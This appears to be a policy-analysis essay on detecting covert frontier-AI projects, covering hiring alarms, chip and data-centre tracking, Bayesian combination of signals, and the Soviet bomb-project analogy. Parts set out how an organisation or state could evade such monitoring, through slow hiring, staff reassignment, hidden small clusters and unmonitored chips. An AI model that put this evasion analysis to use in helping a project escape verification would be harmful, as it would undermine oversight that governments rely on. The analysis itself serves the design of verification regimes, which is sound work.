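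The monitor could also raise the threshold. With clumped hiring, an alarm at twenty arrivals would produce 0.9 false alarms a year, and if the detector still caught 90 per cent of real attempts, half of its alarms would be correct. But the method recognises 79 per cent of listed people, so a newcomer would have to hire nearly thirty of them in four months to reach a count of twenty. Thinking Machines Lab, which had about 30 researchers from top laboratories when it launched, might just have reached the threshold, but xAI would not have. The alarm at eleven would have caught Meta in the summer of 2025, but it would probably have missed xAI and would certainly have missed Mistral, whose early team had only three confirmed names. The assumption that the detector catches 90 per cent of real attempts is therefore generous.

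A shorter list may work better than a higher threshold. The example assumes 6,000 moves a year, which would require a list of 40,000 people if 15 per cent of them change jobs each year. Scher and colleagues attribute only about 5,000 technical staff to the top AI companies. A list of that size would produce 750 moves a year, and the average organisation would gain 0.25 people in each window. If hiring is clumped, the chance that an organisation gains five or more people in a window is then (0.25/1.25)⁵, or 0.00032, so a threshold of five would produce about one false alarm a year.

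At least seven of xAI's founders had worked at incumbent laboratories, so a threshold of five could plausibly have caught the company in 2023. This calculation is optimistic because well-known researchers mostly move to very few places. More than half of the fifty moves that Keenable listed were to Meta. But the calculation supports the impression from xAI's history that a carefully chosen list of names is more useful than a large count.

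### Adding evidence about chips

A newcomer also needs computing power, so the monitor could check whether the organisation that set off the alarm is acquiring chips. The two main ways to do this from outside are to look for data centres and to follow chip sales.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews how well the available methods would find hidden computing capacity. Satellites reliably detect sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but do poorly below that. Large sites are visible because of their cooling. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but give off 10 megawatts of heat, and removing it takes an array of cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery. Only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on a 2,000-square-metre building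 stands out.

A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the kind of air-cooled equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, image-classification software found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. They warn that the 10,000 figure rests on a single published analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

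Other physical evidence has similar limits. Scher and Thiergart consider satellite images unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. Electricity records can reveal a heavy, constant load, but cryptocurrency mines produce the same pattern, and the US government has identified 137 of them, some drawing as much as 500 megawatts. Baker and colleagues expect satellite images to be most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

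The satellite limit also shifts as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a building that draws 10 megawatts would hold about 40,000 H100-equivalents after three years instead of 10,000. Deliberate concealment makes detection harder still. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult to conceal.

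These limits matter less when the newcomer is in a hurry. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed would need about 2.4 years to perform the 3 × 10²⁶ operations that Grok-3 may have taken. A company that wants to train such a model in three months needs something closer to Colossus, which drew about 300 megawatts by September 2025 and would be very hard to overlook. A fast entrant's final training run will therefore usually be visible, but its early research may not be, and that is when news of its hiring would be most useful.

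Tracking chip sales has some advantages over looking for data centres. Scher and Thiergart recommend it because few companies make advanced chips and because several data centres can train one model together. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would collect several years of sales records from chipmakers and server manufacturers. Tracking new chips also still works when projects are small, because inspectors can follow each chip from the factory, whereas hidden sites get much harder to find as they shrink.

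Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips already sold worldwide, or 78 per cent, to the company that owns them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.1 million only to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers sites housing only about 15 per cent of the chips, partly because it deliberately leaves out small sites.

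A chip's owner may also not be its user. SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI, and an ownership register would list those chips under SpaceX. To connect a young company with the chips it uses, the monitor might need rental contracts, which are usually private unless a party announces them. Scher suggests that intelligence agencies could detect such rentals by tracing payments.

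### Combining the two signals

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose, again for illustration, that 80 per cent of organisations making a real attempt have visibly acquired a large number of chips, and 4 per cent of other organisations have. The likelihood ratio is 80/4, or 20.

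Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, takes a simple form when we express probabilities as odds:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

In the clumped example, the odds that any one check concerns a real attempt are about 1 to 3,000. A hiring alarm is 0.9/0.0116, or about 78, times as probable in a real attempt as otherwise. Multiplying both pieces of evidence gives

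1/3,000 × 78 × 20 ≈ 0.52

The chip evidence raises the chance that the alarm is right from 2.5 per cent to about 34 per cent (odds of 0.52 to 1), which would justify a serious investigation but not an accusation.

This multiplication is valid only if the two signals are independent once we know whether the organisation is making an attempt, and they may well not be. The 4 per cent figure describes all organisations without a frontier project, most of which have no particular reason to buy chips. But many of the organisations that set off false hiring alarms are successful AI companies with new money, which hire people and buy chips at the same time. If 40 per cent of the organisations that set off false alarms had recently acquired many chips, the likelihood ratio would be 80/40, or 2, and the probability that an alarm is right would rise only to about 5 per cent. The correct ratio compares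 the share that had recently acquired many chips among real attempts that set off the hiring alarm with the share among false alarms, and nobody has measured it.

The table compares several rules for the clumped example. "Independent" means that organisations that falsely trigger the hiring alarm are no more likely than others to buy chips.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Real attempts caught | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are right |
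|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring only | 90% | 35 | 2.5% |
| Chips only | 80% | 120 | 0.7% |
| Hiring or chips, independent | 98% | 153 | 0.6% |
| Hiring and chips, independent | 72% | 1.4 | 34% |
| Hiring and chips, with chips at 40% of false hiring alarms | 72% | 14 | 5% |

Requiring both signals misses more real attempts and can use up much of the warning time, since chips may arrive long after people. Reflection AI, for example, announced its two large compute deals more than two years after its founding. The monitor could keep an organisation on a watch list after a hiring alarm and wait for evidence of chips, but it would eventually need to remove names, or the list would grow by about 35 organisations a year.

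Two signals can also be linked because they come from the same source. For example, Business Insider's April 2023 story about Musk's AI project reported both the chips and the two DeepMind hires. Counting these as separate confirmations would have meant relying on the same reporters twice, and a mistake about whose project it was would have affected both. Missing evidence can be linked too. A government that hides its recruitment will probably also hide its data centre, so finding neither is less reassuring than it would be if the two were independent.

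Hiring evidence is much more useful when there is already reason to suspect a specific company. The National Research Council gives the example of a polygraph test whose accusations are right 81 per cent of the time when half of those tested are guilty, but only 0.4 per cent of the time when one person in 1,000 is. If an employee's tip made it 50 per cent likely that a named company was building a frontier model, a hiring alarm that was independent of the tip and had a likelihood ratio of 78 would raise the probability to about 99 per cent. A monitor that cannot find unknown projects on its own could therefore still help to confirm or dismiss reports of them.

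### What an alarm is evidence of

Someone who sees an alarm might conclude that an organisation is hiring experienced model-builders, that it wants them for a frontier model, or that the work is forbidden. A count of arrivals is direct evidence only of hiring, and even then it can be wrong. The count may rise because several people updated their profiles late and at once, or because a takeover put the same people, in the same jobs, under a new owner.

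Real hiring may have nothing to do with a frontier model. Experienced people also go to companies that build products on other firms' models, and to banks, chip designers and universities. Companies also change their plans. Reflection AI set out to build software that writes code and later turned to large general-purpose models, so even a correct judgment of its purpose in March 2024 would have become outdated. A company's job advertisements and chips are better evidence of its purpose than its recruits' past employers.

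Hiring data cannot show whether the work is forbidden, because that is a legal question. No international agreement currently prohibits anyone from training a frontier model, and Meta's recruitment in 2025 was lawful and public. The kind of agreement that Scher discusses would ban some research and allow other research under monitoring, and companies such as OpenAI could keep serving their existing models. A permitted laboratory might hire exactly the people a forbidden project would want.

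The detector's accuracy depends on what the monitor is looking for. The worked example assumed one attempt a year to build a frontier model, whether lawful or not. Suppose instead that an agreement lets licensed companies build such models, and the monitor is looking for an unlicensed project that appears once in twenty years. Alarms set off by lawful attempts would then be false. Even with independent arrivals, only about 5 per cent of alarms would be right, compared with 97 per cent in the worked example. With clumped arrivals, about one in 800 would be right. The same detector would be more accurate under a ban on all frontier development, which would remove the lawful attempts and much of the ordinary hiring.

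### When organisations know about the monitor

All these calculations assume that nobody is trying to avoid detection. An analyst would set the threshold using cases such as xAI and Meta, which had little reason to hide their recruitment and sometimes advertised it. The National Research Council found that polygraph tests had some value with inexperienced people who weren't trained to beat them, and warned that countermeasures would make screening less worthwhile. Axelsson similarly expected more attackers to target intrusion detection systems as those systems became more common.

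An organisation that wanted to stay unnoticed would leave fewer traces and avoid looking unusual. Innocent organisations would probably do some of the same, since they might not want to spend weeks answering an inspector's questions and their employees might resent having their careers watched. Public records would then become less complete for everyone, and last year's normal rate would no longer be a reliable baseline for this year's hiring. A monitor could rely less on voluntary records by using payroll or tax data, if it had legal access to them.

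Concealment most weakens the reassurance that the monitor can give. Suppose analysts think there is a 20 per cent chance that a hidden project exists, and they investigate every alarm for a year and find nothing. If the detector catches 90 per cent of projects, the probability falls to about 2 per cent. If it catches only 30 per cent because the people running projects know about it and hide their activity, the probability falls only to 15 per cent. A government that believed the 90 per cent figure might also relax its other efforts, a danger the National Research Council raised about polygraphs.

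An organisation that hires slowly to avoid detection loses time, and one that avoids hiring well-known people goes without some of the best. A detector might therefore delay a project even if it never catches it. The National Research Council thought that lie-detector tests could deter some wrongdoing even if they rarely caught anyone, and that the effect would be stronger if people did not know exactly where the threshold was. But keeping the threshold secret would also make it harder for wrongly suspected organisations to challenge an alarm, and for outsiders to check how often the detector is mistaken.

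## Whether a state project would need to recruit this way

A government that wanted to escape a hiring detector could reassign people instead of hiring anyone, which would work better than hiring slowly. This is plausible for a large AI power, which has plenty of skilled people and can redirect an existing laboratory. Many of the methods are public, and AI systems now do part of the work. However, building a frontier model takes experience with very large training runs. Few people have that experience, and their current employers would notice their absence.

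### How many people a project needs

Published estimates of how many people matter to frontier AI run from 150 to tens of millions, mostly because they count different groups.

| Group | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People a laboratory head would trust with a giant compute budget | Fewer than 150 | David Luan, 2025 |
| Experts able to contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip fabrication | Hundreds to thousands | Scher and Thiergart |
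| Technical staff at the top AI companies | About 5,000 | Scher and colleagues |
| Researchers relevant to frontier development | Thousands or tens of thousands | Scher |
| All software engineers and staff of AI chip companies | Tens of millions | Scher and colleagues |

Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure. A monitor would have to know about roughly that many people, but a project needs only enough to build one model. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI credits 168 contributors for Kimi K2, DeepSeek credits nearly 300 for V4, and Xiaomi lists a core team of 57 for MiMo-V2-Flash. These lists are a loose measure, but they suggest that one project needs roughly 50 to 300 people with relevant experience. The United States and China each have several times that number, but most other countries probably don't.

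### People already in the country

The best recent evidence on where China's AI researchers work is *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang 2025), from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. It started from a sample of 675 researchers who had papers accepted in 2019 at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were then working or studying at US institutions. Six years later, 87 of the 100 were still at US institutions, ten had left for Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

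So China's pool of AI researchers has grown mainly at home and has not depended on a mass return of emigrants. Chinese institutions employed or taught 11 per cent of the NeurIPS researchers sampled in 2019 and 28 per cent of those in 2022, while the US share fell from 59 to 42 per cent. Sheehan and Zhuang also see signs that more of the best Chinese graduates are staying in China instead of going to America first. A researcher who studies and then works in Beijing never appears in US payroll or visa records, so an American monitor would miss most of this growth.

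The ten who did go back show that small numbers can matter. Two founded start-ups, two took leading roles at technology giants and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and set up Moonshot AI in 2023, and an alert set to trigger at a dozen returnees would have missed him.

These figures cover people who write research papers, who overlap only partly with the people who build large models. They also include only people who were in America in 2019, not those who arrived later. The sample is 100 people, so the true share who returned could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 18 per cent. Even at 18 per cent, about four-fifths of this group would have stayed abroad, and China still built several strong laboratories.

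An American project would face a different problem, since most of the country's experts work for private companies and the government cannot simply assign them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) examines how the government could bring in technical experts during an AI crisis. They would often need security clearances, which only US citizens can obtain. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take from six months to over a year. Past drug use can disqualify people or deter them from applying, especially in Silicon Valley. Many experts also own shares or options in AI companies, which could create a conflict of interest under federal rules.

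More than half of the AI researchers whom Akcigit and colleagues counted in US industry were born abroad. Some have since become citizens, but a project that required security clearances would lose a good part of any American lab's staff and might have to recruit replacements from elsewhere. A president could relax the rules to move faster, and a project that stayed inside a company might avoid some of them. The obstacles are therefore weaker for a project that a government delegates than for one it runs itself.

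### Redirecting a laboratory

The easiest way to staff a secret project would be to give the work to a laboratory that already has the team. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* presents three fictional scenarios for how Beijing might handle a Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, using an imagined GLM 6 from Z.ai. In the "black-box" scenario, the model stays inside laboratories and government ministries, and the rest of the world hears only rumours. Nothing about this scenario is technically hard. Nobody would have to change employer, so a detector that counts arrivals would miss the project.

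A government can also move an existing group. In November 2022 a group of Beijing researchers working towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks, set up an institute in Wuhan with Peking University's name on it. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* reports that the institute was to build a "large-scale social simulator", with the city as a test bed. Outsiders know who founded the institute because it was public, but a secret one could draw on an existing group in the same way.

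Reassignment leaves gaps at the laboratory that loses people, and the gaps are easier to see at a smaller laboratory. Fifty people would be about 4 per cent of the contributors Google credited on Gemini 1.5, but a sixth of those DeepSeek credited on V4. If the fifty included the few who understand the largest training runs, DeepSeek's next model might come late or score lower than expected on public benchmarks, and outsiders would see either. They might also notice if the people who moved stopped publishing or travelling.

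But laboratories fall short of expectations for many reasons. xAI fell behind in 2026 while its founders were leaving, and it is still unclear which caused the other. A laboratory could also hire people to fill the gaps, and a modest rise in hiring at a well-known AI company would not look unusual. The gaps are better evidence when an analyst already suspects a particular laboratory and knows its senior staff by name.

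### What can be learned without recruits

A state could also try to rely on less experienced people. In 2020 OpenAI published detailed information on GPT-3's design, training recipe and data, and in 2022 Google published detailed work on how capability depends on compute, data and model design. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* treats such openness as a lapsed norm that the American industry should restore. Developers of open-weight models still disclose a good deal, and DeepSeek built a strong model mainly with recent graduates.

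Early research also needs little hardware. Barnett (2025), an analysis of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 cited by Scher, found that about half of the innovations took less than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ operations in total. Eight H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed would perform that many in under four days.

Both figures fall below the limits in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would monitor groups of chips above 16 H100-equivalents and training runs above 10²² operations. The treaty would separately restrict the research itself, but a small team breaking that rule could do half of this kind of work on unmonitored chips. The team would need a few good researchers and perhaps no visible recruitment.

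The weakness of this argument is that Barnett measured the resources used to develop the ideas that worked. Those ideas also had to be tested in a large model, where many ideas fail. Scher cites a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefits of several of the most consequential innovations differ between small and large scale. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, one commenter put the share of algorithmic progress that depends on scale at about 90 per cent. The commenter gave no source, so the figure shows little beyond how confident some people in the debate are.

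Some of a laboratory's knowledge is also hard to convey in a paper. An article can describe a new architecture, but it can't contain a huge library of training tasks or all the code written for one type of chip. A state with good graduates and public papers would have to redevelop these on its own large cluster, and its mistakes would use up time and computing power that experienced recruits could save.

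The strongest reason to expect recruitment is Luan's view that fewer than 150 people deserve a giant compute budget. If he is right, a state that lacks such people would have to hire them away from other employers, who would notice. But his number is one executive's opinion about whom he would trust, and Chinese laboratories have trained strong models with staff who would probably not have been on an American list. The argument is therefore much stronger for a country that has never trained a large model than for the United States or China.

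### AI systems as staff

A project that cannot recruit people might use AI systems instead. Scher expects that by the time an international agreement takes effect, AI systems will probably do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it. A state can run as many copies of an AI system as its chips allow, and adding copies would not leave signs of hiring such as updated LinkedIn profiles or departures from other employers.

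The laboratories' own figures for 2026 suggest this is happening quickly. Anthropic reported in June that its Claude models had written more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May. In September it said that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Also in September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

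Each figure comes from a company that sells AI systems. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much work Claude had led, and people supervised that work. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, because deciding what to build takes a lot of judgment but little code. OpenAI acknowledged that people still set its research priorities, and more than half of its agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. Noahpinion calls for companies to publish more about how far they have automated research, so that outside experts can study it.

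If we take Anthropic's 26 per cent at face value and make the generous assumption that a project could do without the same share of its staff, a team of 168 would shrink to about 124. That would still be a large number of specialists to find. If the share rose to 90 per cent, the project would need only 17, fewer people than DeepSeek or Moonshot could easily spare. The trend in this share from February to August therefore matters more than its level, although six months of one company's ratings are a weak basis for projecting it.

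A covert project may also be unable to use the best systems. It could not safely do its research through an American company's service, since the company could see the requests. It would have to use its own country's strongest model or an open-weight one, and run the copies on its own chips. Chips that are running AI researchers are unavailable for experiments. Human staff don't take up chips in this way, so a project with plenty of people and few chips might gain less from automation than Anthropic does.

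Automation makes a hiring alarm less useful. Scher points out that AI systems that do research are much harder to detect than human researchers, especially when the models are small enough to run on consumer hardware. But intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than intensive monitoring of people.

### Three kinds of state

How much a government would have to recruit depends largely on what its country already has.

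| Kind of state | Examples | Likely source of staff | Value of a hiring alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has frontier laboratories | United States, China | Reassignment from laboratories, universities and the military | Low |
| Has strong researchers but no frontier laboratory of its own | Britain, Canada | Universities, local offices of foreign companies, returning emigrants | Moderate |
| Has money but few specialists | United Arab Emirates | Foreign recruits and contractors | High |

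American and Chinese planners worry most about each other's countries. Both are in the first row, where a hiring alarm works worst. Other countries would be easier to watch but are less likely to have the chips.

Britain is a borderline case. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so many people who have worked on the largest training runs live there, but their employer is American. If the British government recruited them, Google would know roughly how many staff it had lost. Canada's universities have trained many leading researchers, including two of xAI's founders, and its government could ask academics for help without any of them changing employer. But it would have more trouble finding people in Canada who have worked on the largest runs.

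Countries can move between these groups. In 2019, Chinese institutions had only slightly more of the NeurIPS researchers in the Carnegie sample than European ones did. China had strong researchers but no laboratory that could match the American leaders. It now has several close competitors, built mostly by people already in the country and a small number of influential returnees. China did this openly, over years and with huge investment. A state that tried the same thing in secret would have to do without much of the commercial competition that trained China's engineers.

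The United Arab Emirates recruited from abroad. In 2019 Abu Dhabi founded a university devoted to AI and hired Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, as president. A separate state-funded institute in the city built a family of models called Falcon, with help from researchers at LightOn, a Paris company. The largest, trained on Amazon's cloud and released in September 2023, had 180 billion weights, and its developers ranked it just behind GPT-4. In 2025 the university opened laboratories in Silicon Valley and Paris, where the people it wanted to hire already lived.

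The Emirates wanted publicity, so the fact that this recruitment was easy to follow is only weak evidence that a secret effort would be. Contractors and foreign offices would also help a state hide its hiring, because the researchers would not have to move to the Gulf or join an Emirati employer. But they would still have a new employer, in countries with good records and inquisitive reporters. If a hundred of them took such jobs within a year, that would be hard to hide from the laboratories they had left. Only ten of the 100 researchers in the Carnegie group went to China in six years, which suggests that a large, sudden flow to one country would be unusual.

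### A model of a covert Chinese project

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, has made the most detailed public attempt to estimate what a covert state project could do. Its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, recommends that the United States and China slow AI development together, put nearly all AI chips in data centres that both sides can inspect, and make research public. The group then asks how much China could hide if it tried to cheat.

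It estimates, with 80 per cent confidence, that China could secretly acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI-relevant compute. The main assumptions are that the United States carries out the recommended policies competently, that China is just as competent at diverting chips, and that China begins a year before the agreement starts. The acquisition counts as secret if Washington has no unambiguous evidence of a violation, even if it has strong suspicions. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a follow-up post on open questions, a reader gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and a reply adds that this figure does not allow for detection.

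In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so 1.5 million would be 0.75 per cent of the total. The same percentages would amount to far fewer chips today. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents and the world's at about 20 million, so 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's supply would be 20,000 to 280,000. The top of that range exceeds the cluster on which xAI trained Grok-3, though the leading laboratories have since moved to larger ones.

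Other evidence suggests that the estimate depends heavily on good enforcement. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median of 660,000 is more than twice the top of the converted range. These figures indicate how much got past existing US export controls, though smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden from intelligence agencies, and many probably serve ordinary companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracing could eventually leave around a million chips unaccounted for worldwide, which sets a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

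Chips matter so much in the model because the group thinks a shortage of them slows research almost in proportion. It estimates that a tenfold cut in compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about six times slower, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8. If a second tenfold cut had the same effect, a project with a hundredth of the compute would go 36 times slower, with a range of 12 to 64. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, summarises the conclusion in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that a covert project with 1.5 per cent of the world's compute would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox similarly report that a project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones, since about 99 per cent of compute sits in large data centres that states could declare.

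The group's members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and say they still have "substantial uncertainty". Most of the doubt about the sixfold figure comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. Alexander warns that chips and algorithms get better every year, so a dangerous model that takes a city-sized data centre today might one day need only the hardware of a university department. Critics in the online discussion think someone could find a far more efficient way of learning much sooner, and that a small hidden cluster would then be enough.

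Neither the follow-up post nor Alexander's summary gives a staff count. The scenario's rules would reduce the need for recruits, because a covert team could read the research that everyone else had to publish. Under a research ban like the one Scher discusses, less would be published, and people who already knew the methods would be more useful to a cheating government. Either way, a government that began diverting chips a year before an agreement could assign its staff during that year, when a few dozen specialists changing jobs would still look like ordinary AI hiring.

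## When people disappear from public view

If a government reassigns researchers to a secret laboratory, a detector that counts hires will miss the move. But the researchers might stop publishing papers, speaking at conferences, reviewing other people's work or updating their profiles, and someone who knew their habits could notice.

In 1942 a young Soviet physicist inferred from the lack of papers in American journals that the United States was secretly working on an atomic bomb.

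### What Georgy Flyorov noticed

Georgy Flyorov (also spelled Flerov) had himself researched fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, which Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in 1938. In 1940 Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak, working under Igor Kurchatov in Leningrad, found that uranium nuclei sometimes split without a neutron to trigger them.

Physicists in several countries were publishing openly on fission at the time, although some had tried to stop this. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's account of the bomb project, describes an attempt in spring 1939 to end publication by voluntary agreement. Leading American and British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot in France refused, and papers kept appearing for about another year. In April 1940 Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control publication in all American scientific journals,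 mainly because of uranium. According to *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025), papers on atomic subjects stopped appearing in the journals at the end of 1940.

Flyorov joined the Soviet armed forces after Germany invaded in June 1941. A biographical entry, *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, describes him trying to keep up with uranium research while serving in a reconnaissance squadron. He noticed that foreign articles, which had appeared regularly before the war, had stopped, and he concluded that other countries had classified the work and were building a bomb.

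He then tried to persuade others. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* describes a 1942 letter to Kurchatov with pages of calculations and a sketch of an experimental bomb. When Kurchatov did not reply, Flyorov wrote to Stalin. A review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books dates the letter to Stalin to April 1942, about sixteen months after the papers disappeared.

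Flyorov noticed the gap because he expected American laboratories to respond to his own discovery, and none did. Igor Golovin, a colleague of Kurchatov's, said this lack of response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb, according to the American physicist Herbert York's record of a conversation with him, which the bookseller Ptak quotes.

### What the silence could not prove

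Flyorov was right that a secret project existed, but he could not tell from the journals how far it had got. In April 1942 nobody had yet achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago managed it about eight months later.

The silence also had an innocent explanation, because American scientists were withholding much more than fission research. During the war, TIME reported that the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council had announced voluntary censorship of all US scientific publications, to keep data of even indirect military value from the enemy. *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, had so little to print that it went from two issues a month to one. The same TIME article reported that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret, so its readers could have learned part of what Flyorov deduced.

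Scientists kept producing results during the war. APS News (2024) describes a 1946 statement on releasing research that had been withheld, in which the army wanted to publish as much as national security allowed.

Soviet nuclear physicists also stopped publishing on fission in 1941, but they had no bomb project. Kurchatov spent that autumn protecting ships of the Black Sea Fleet from magnetic mines, and most of his colleagues were doing other war work. An American who noticed in early 1942 that the papers had stopped, and who reasoned as Flyorov did, would have wrongly concluded that the Soviets were building a bomb.

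Moscow had better evidence than the journals provided, because intelligence about foreign atomic work began arriving in the autumn of 1941, according to Kovalchuk and colleagues. It included the Maud Report, in which a British scientific committee concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible. Holloway thinks the report almost certainly came from John Cairncross, a Soviet agent in Britain. The Soviet government also had reports of a German project. Information on the American work followed. In *Letter from Boris Merkulov* (1944), Merkulov, then the Soviet commissar for state security, credits agents with important data from 1942 and 1943 on how that work began.

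History Today's *Radioactive Leak* describes the suspicion of the secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, that the reports of 1941 were a ploy to draw the Soviet Union into expensive and useless research. Flyorov's argument could have eased that suspicion, since he had reached the same conclusion from public journals without seeing the reports. It is unclear whether it did. The museum doubts that Stalin ever saw the letter, and The New York Review of Books doubts that it would have made a difference on its own.

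Historians also disagree about when Stalin learned of the Western plans. According to another review of Holloway's book, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, Beria drew Stalin's attention to them in early 1942. Kovalchuk and colleagues, who work at the institute named after Kurchatov, date Beria's written summary to that autumn and give the scientists a good share of the credit. On 28 September 1942 the State Defence Committee ordered uranium research to resume. If the silence in the journals contributed to that decision, so did several better sources.

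### Projects that outsiders missed

The new Soviet project left outsiders much less to notice. Laboratory No. 2, which Kurchatov set up in Moscow in April 1943, had only about 100 staff a year later, including support workers. He chose his senior people from physicists who already knew one another, so there was no recruitment drive. They had also been publicly silent since 1941, so moving from one secret job to another created no new absence. A government could use the same method deliberately by first giving researchers dull but plausible defence work and then changing the task.

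In 1945 many Western military men and politicians thought the Soviet Union would need many years to build an atomic bomb, but it tested its first in August 1949. Many scientists had disagreed with them because they had met Soviet physicists before political terror ended most personal contact in 1937. What they knew about these people was good evidence of what the country could do.

Evidence about people did help to locate part of the project. CIA's *On Soviet Nuclear Scent* describes letters from German specialists who went to work in the Soviet Union after the war. One specialist, Nikolaus Riehl, wrote from Elektrostal, a small town about 60 kilometres east of Moscow. In March 1947 a letter from his secretary, postmarked Moscow, confirmed the location and mentioned colleagues living there. Intelligence officers inferred that the Soviets were organising uranium ore processing in or near the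 town. They could infer this because the Germans, unlike most of the physicists in Kurchatov's laboratory, had people at home to write to.

Iraq is the best-known case of a nuclear programme that inspectors missed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, report that its system largely overlooked Iraq's extensive secret programme, which came to light in 1991. The IAEA concentrated on the sites and materials that governments declared, using periodic inspections, seals, cameras and operating records, but Iraq worked at undeclared sites and bought equipment abroad.

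None of those methods recorded where scientists were working. If a physicist left a declared reactor for an undeclared workshop, the seals would still be intact and the records would balance. Whether watching scientists would have exposed the programme depends on how regularly Iraq's physicists had published beforehand, and on whether anyone abroad knew their work well enough to notice when the papers stopped.

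Allison and Herzog give a good reason for the emphasis on material. Enriching uranium or separating plutonium needs large plants or gives off detectable emissions, whereas a small laboratory can do the final work of assembling a weapon. Monitoring AI through chips similarly concentrates on the bulkiest input and can miss people who work with few chips.

### How the nuclear agency uses scientific papers

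After Iraq the IAEA gained wider powers under an agreement called the Additional Protocol, which applies only to countries that accept it. The exposure of a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and of secret work in Iran, later led monitors to make more use of open sources. These include scientific papers, which the agency systematically collects and analyses for its safeguards work, according to Scher.

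Countries that accept the protocol also have to declare research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if it uses no nuclear material, so the agency's analysts can compare the declarations with the papers. If an institute publishes on uranium enrichment and its government has never declared such work there, inspectors have a specific question to ask. This method relies on published papers, which identify an institute and a subject. Flyorov's relied on noticing what scientists had stopped publishing, which is less specific because a missing paper doesn't identify either.

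Scher thinks the practice would transfer easily to public AI research. He expects it to work mainly against people who break the rules without hiding, such as researchers who publish forbidden results for ideological reasons. Against a covert project, analysts would have to look for absences, and a ban would make those harder to interpret because researchers who obeyed it would also stop publishing on forbidden subjects. Scher's catalogue also includes prepublication review of permitted research, which would delay some lawful papers and stop others.

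### Ten absences in two groups

How much an absence means depends on how often the person used to be present. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts follow two groups of 100 researchers for a year. People in one group publish an average of four papers a year. People in the other publish 0.3, or about one paper every three years. If papers arrive independently, the chance that someone publishes nothing in a year is

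P(no papers) = e^(−average papers per year)

which is 1.8 per cent for a regular author and 74 per cent for an occasional one. Now suppose a government moves ten people from each group to a secret project and they publish nothing.

| | 100 regular authors | 100 occasional authors |
|---|---|---|
| Average papers per person | 4 | 0.3 |
| Silent people in an ordinary year | 2 | 74 |
| Silent people after ten join the project | 12 | 77 |
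| Chance of at least that many in an ordinary year | Less than one in a million | About 30% |
| Share of silent people who are on the project | 86% | 13% |

Ten absences stand out among regular authors but not among occasional ones. A year without papers is about 55 times as probable for a regular author who has joined the project as for one who has not. For an occasional author the ratio is only about 1.35, so a year without papers is almost no evidence that she has joined.

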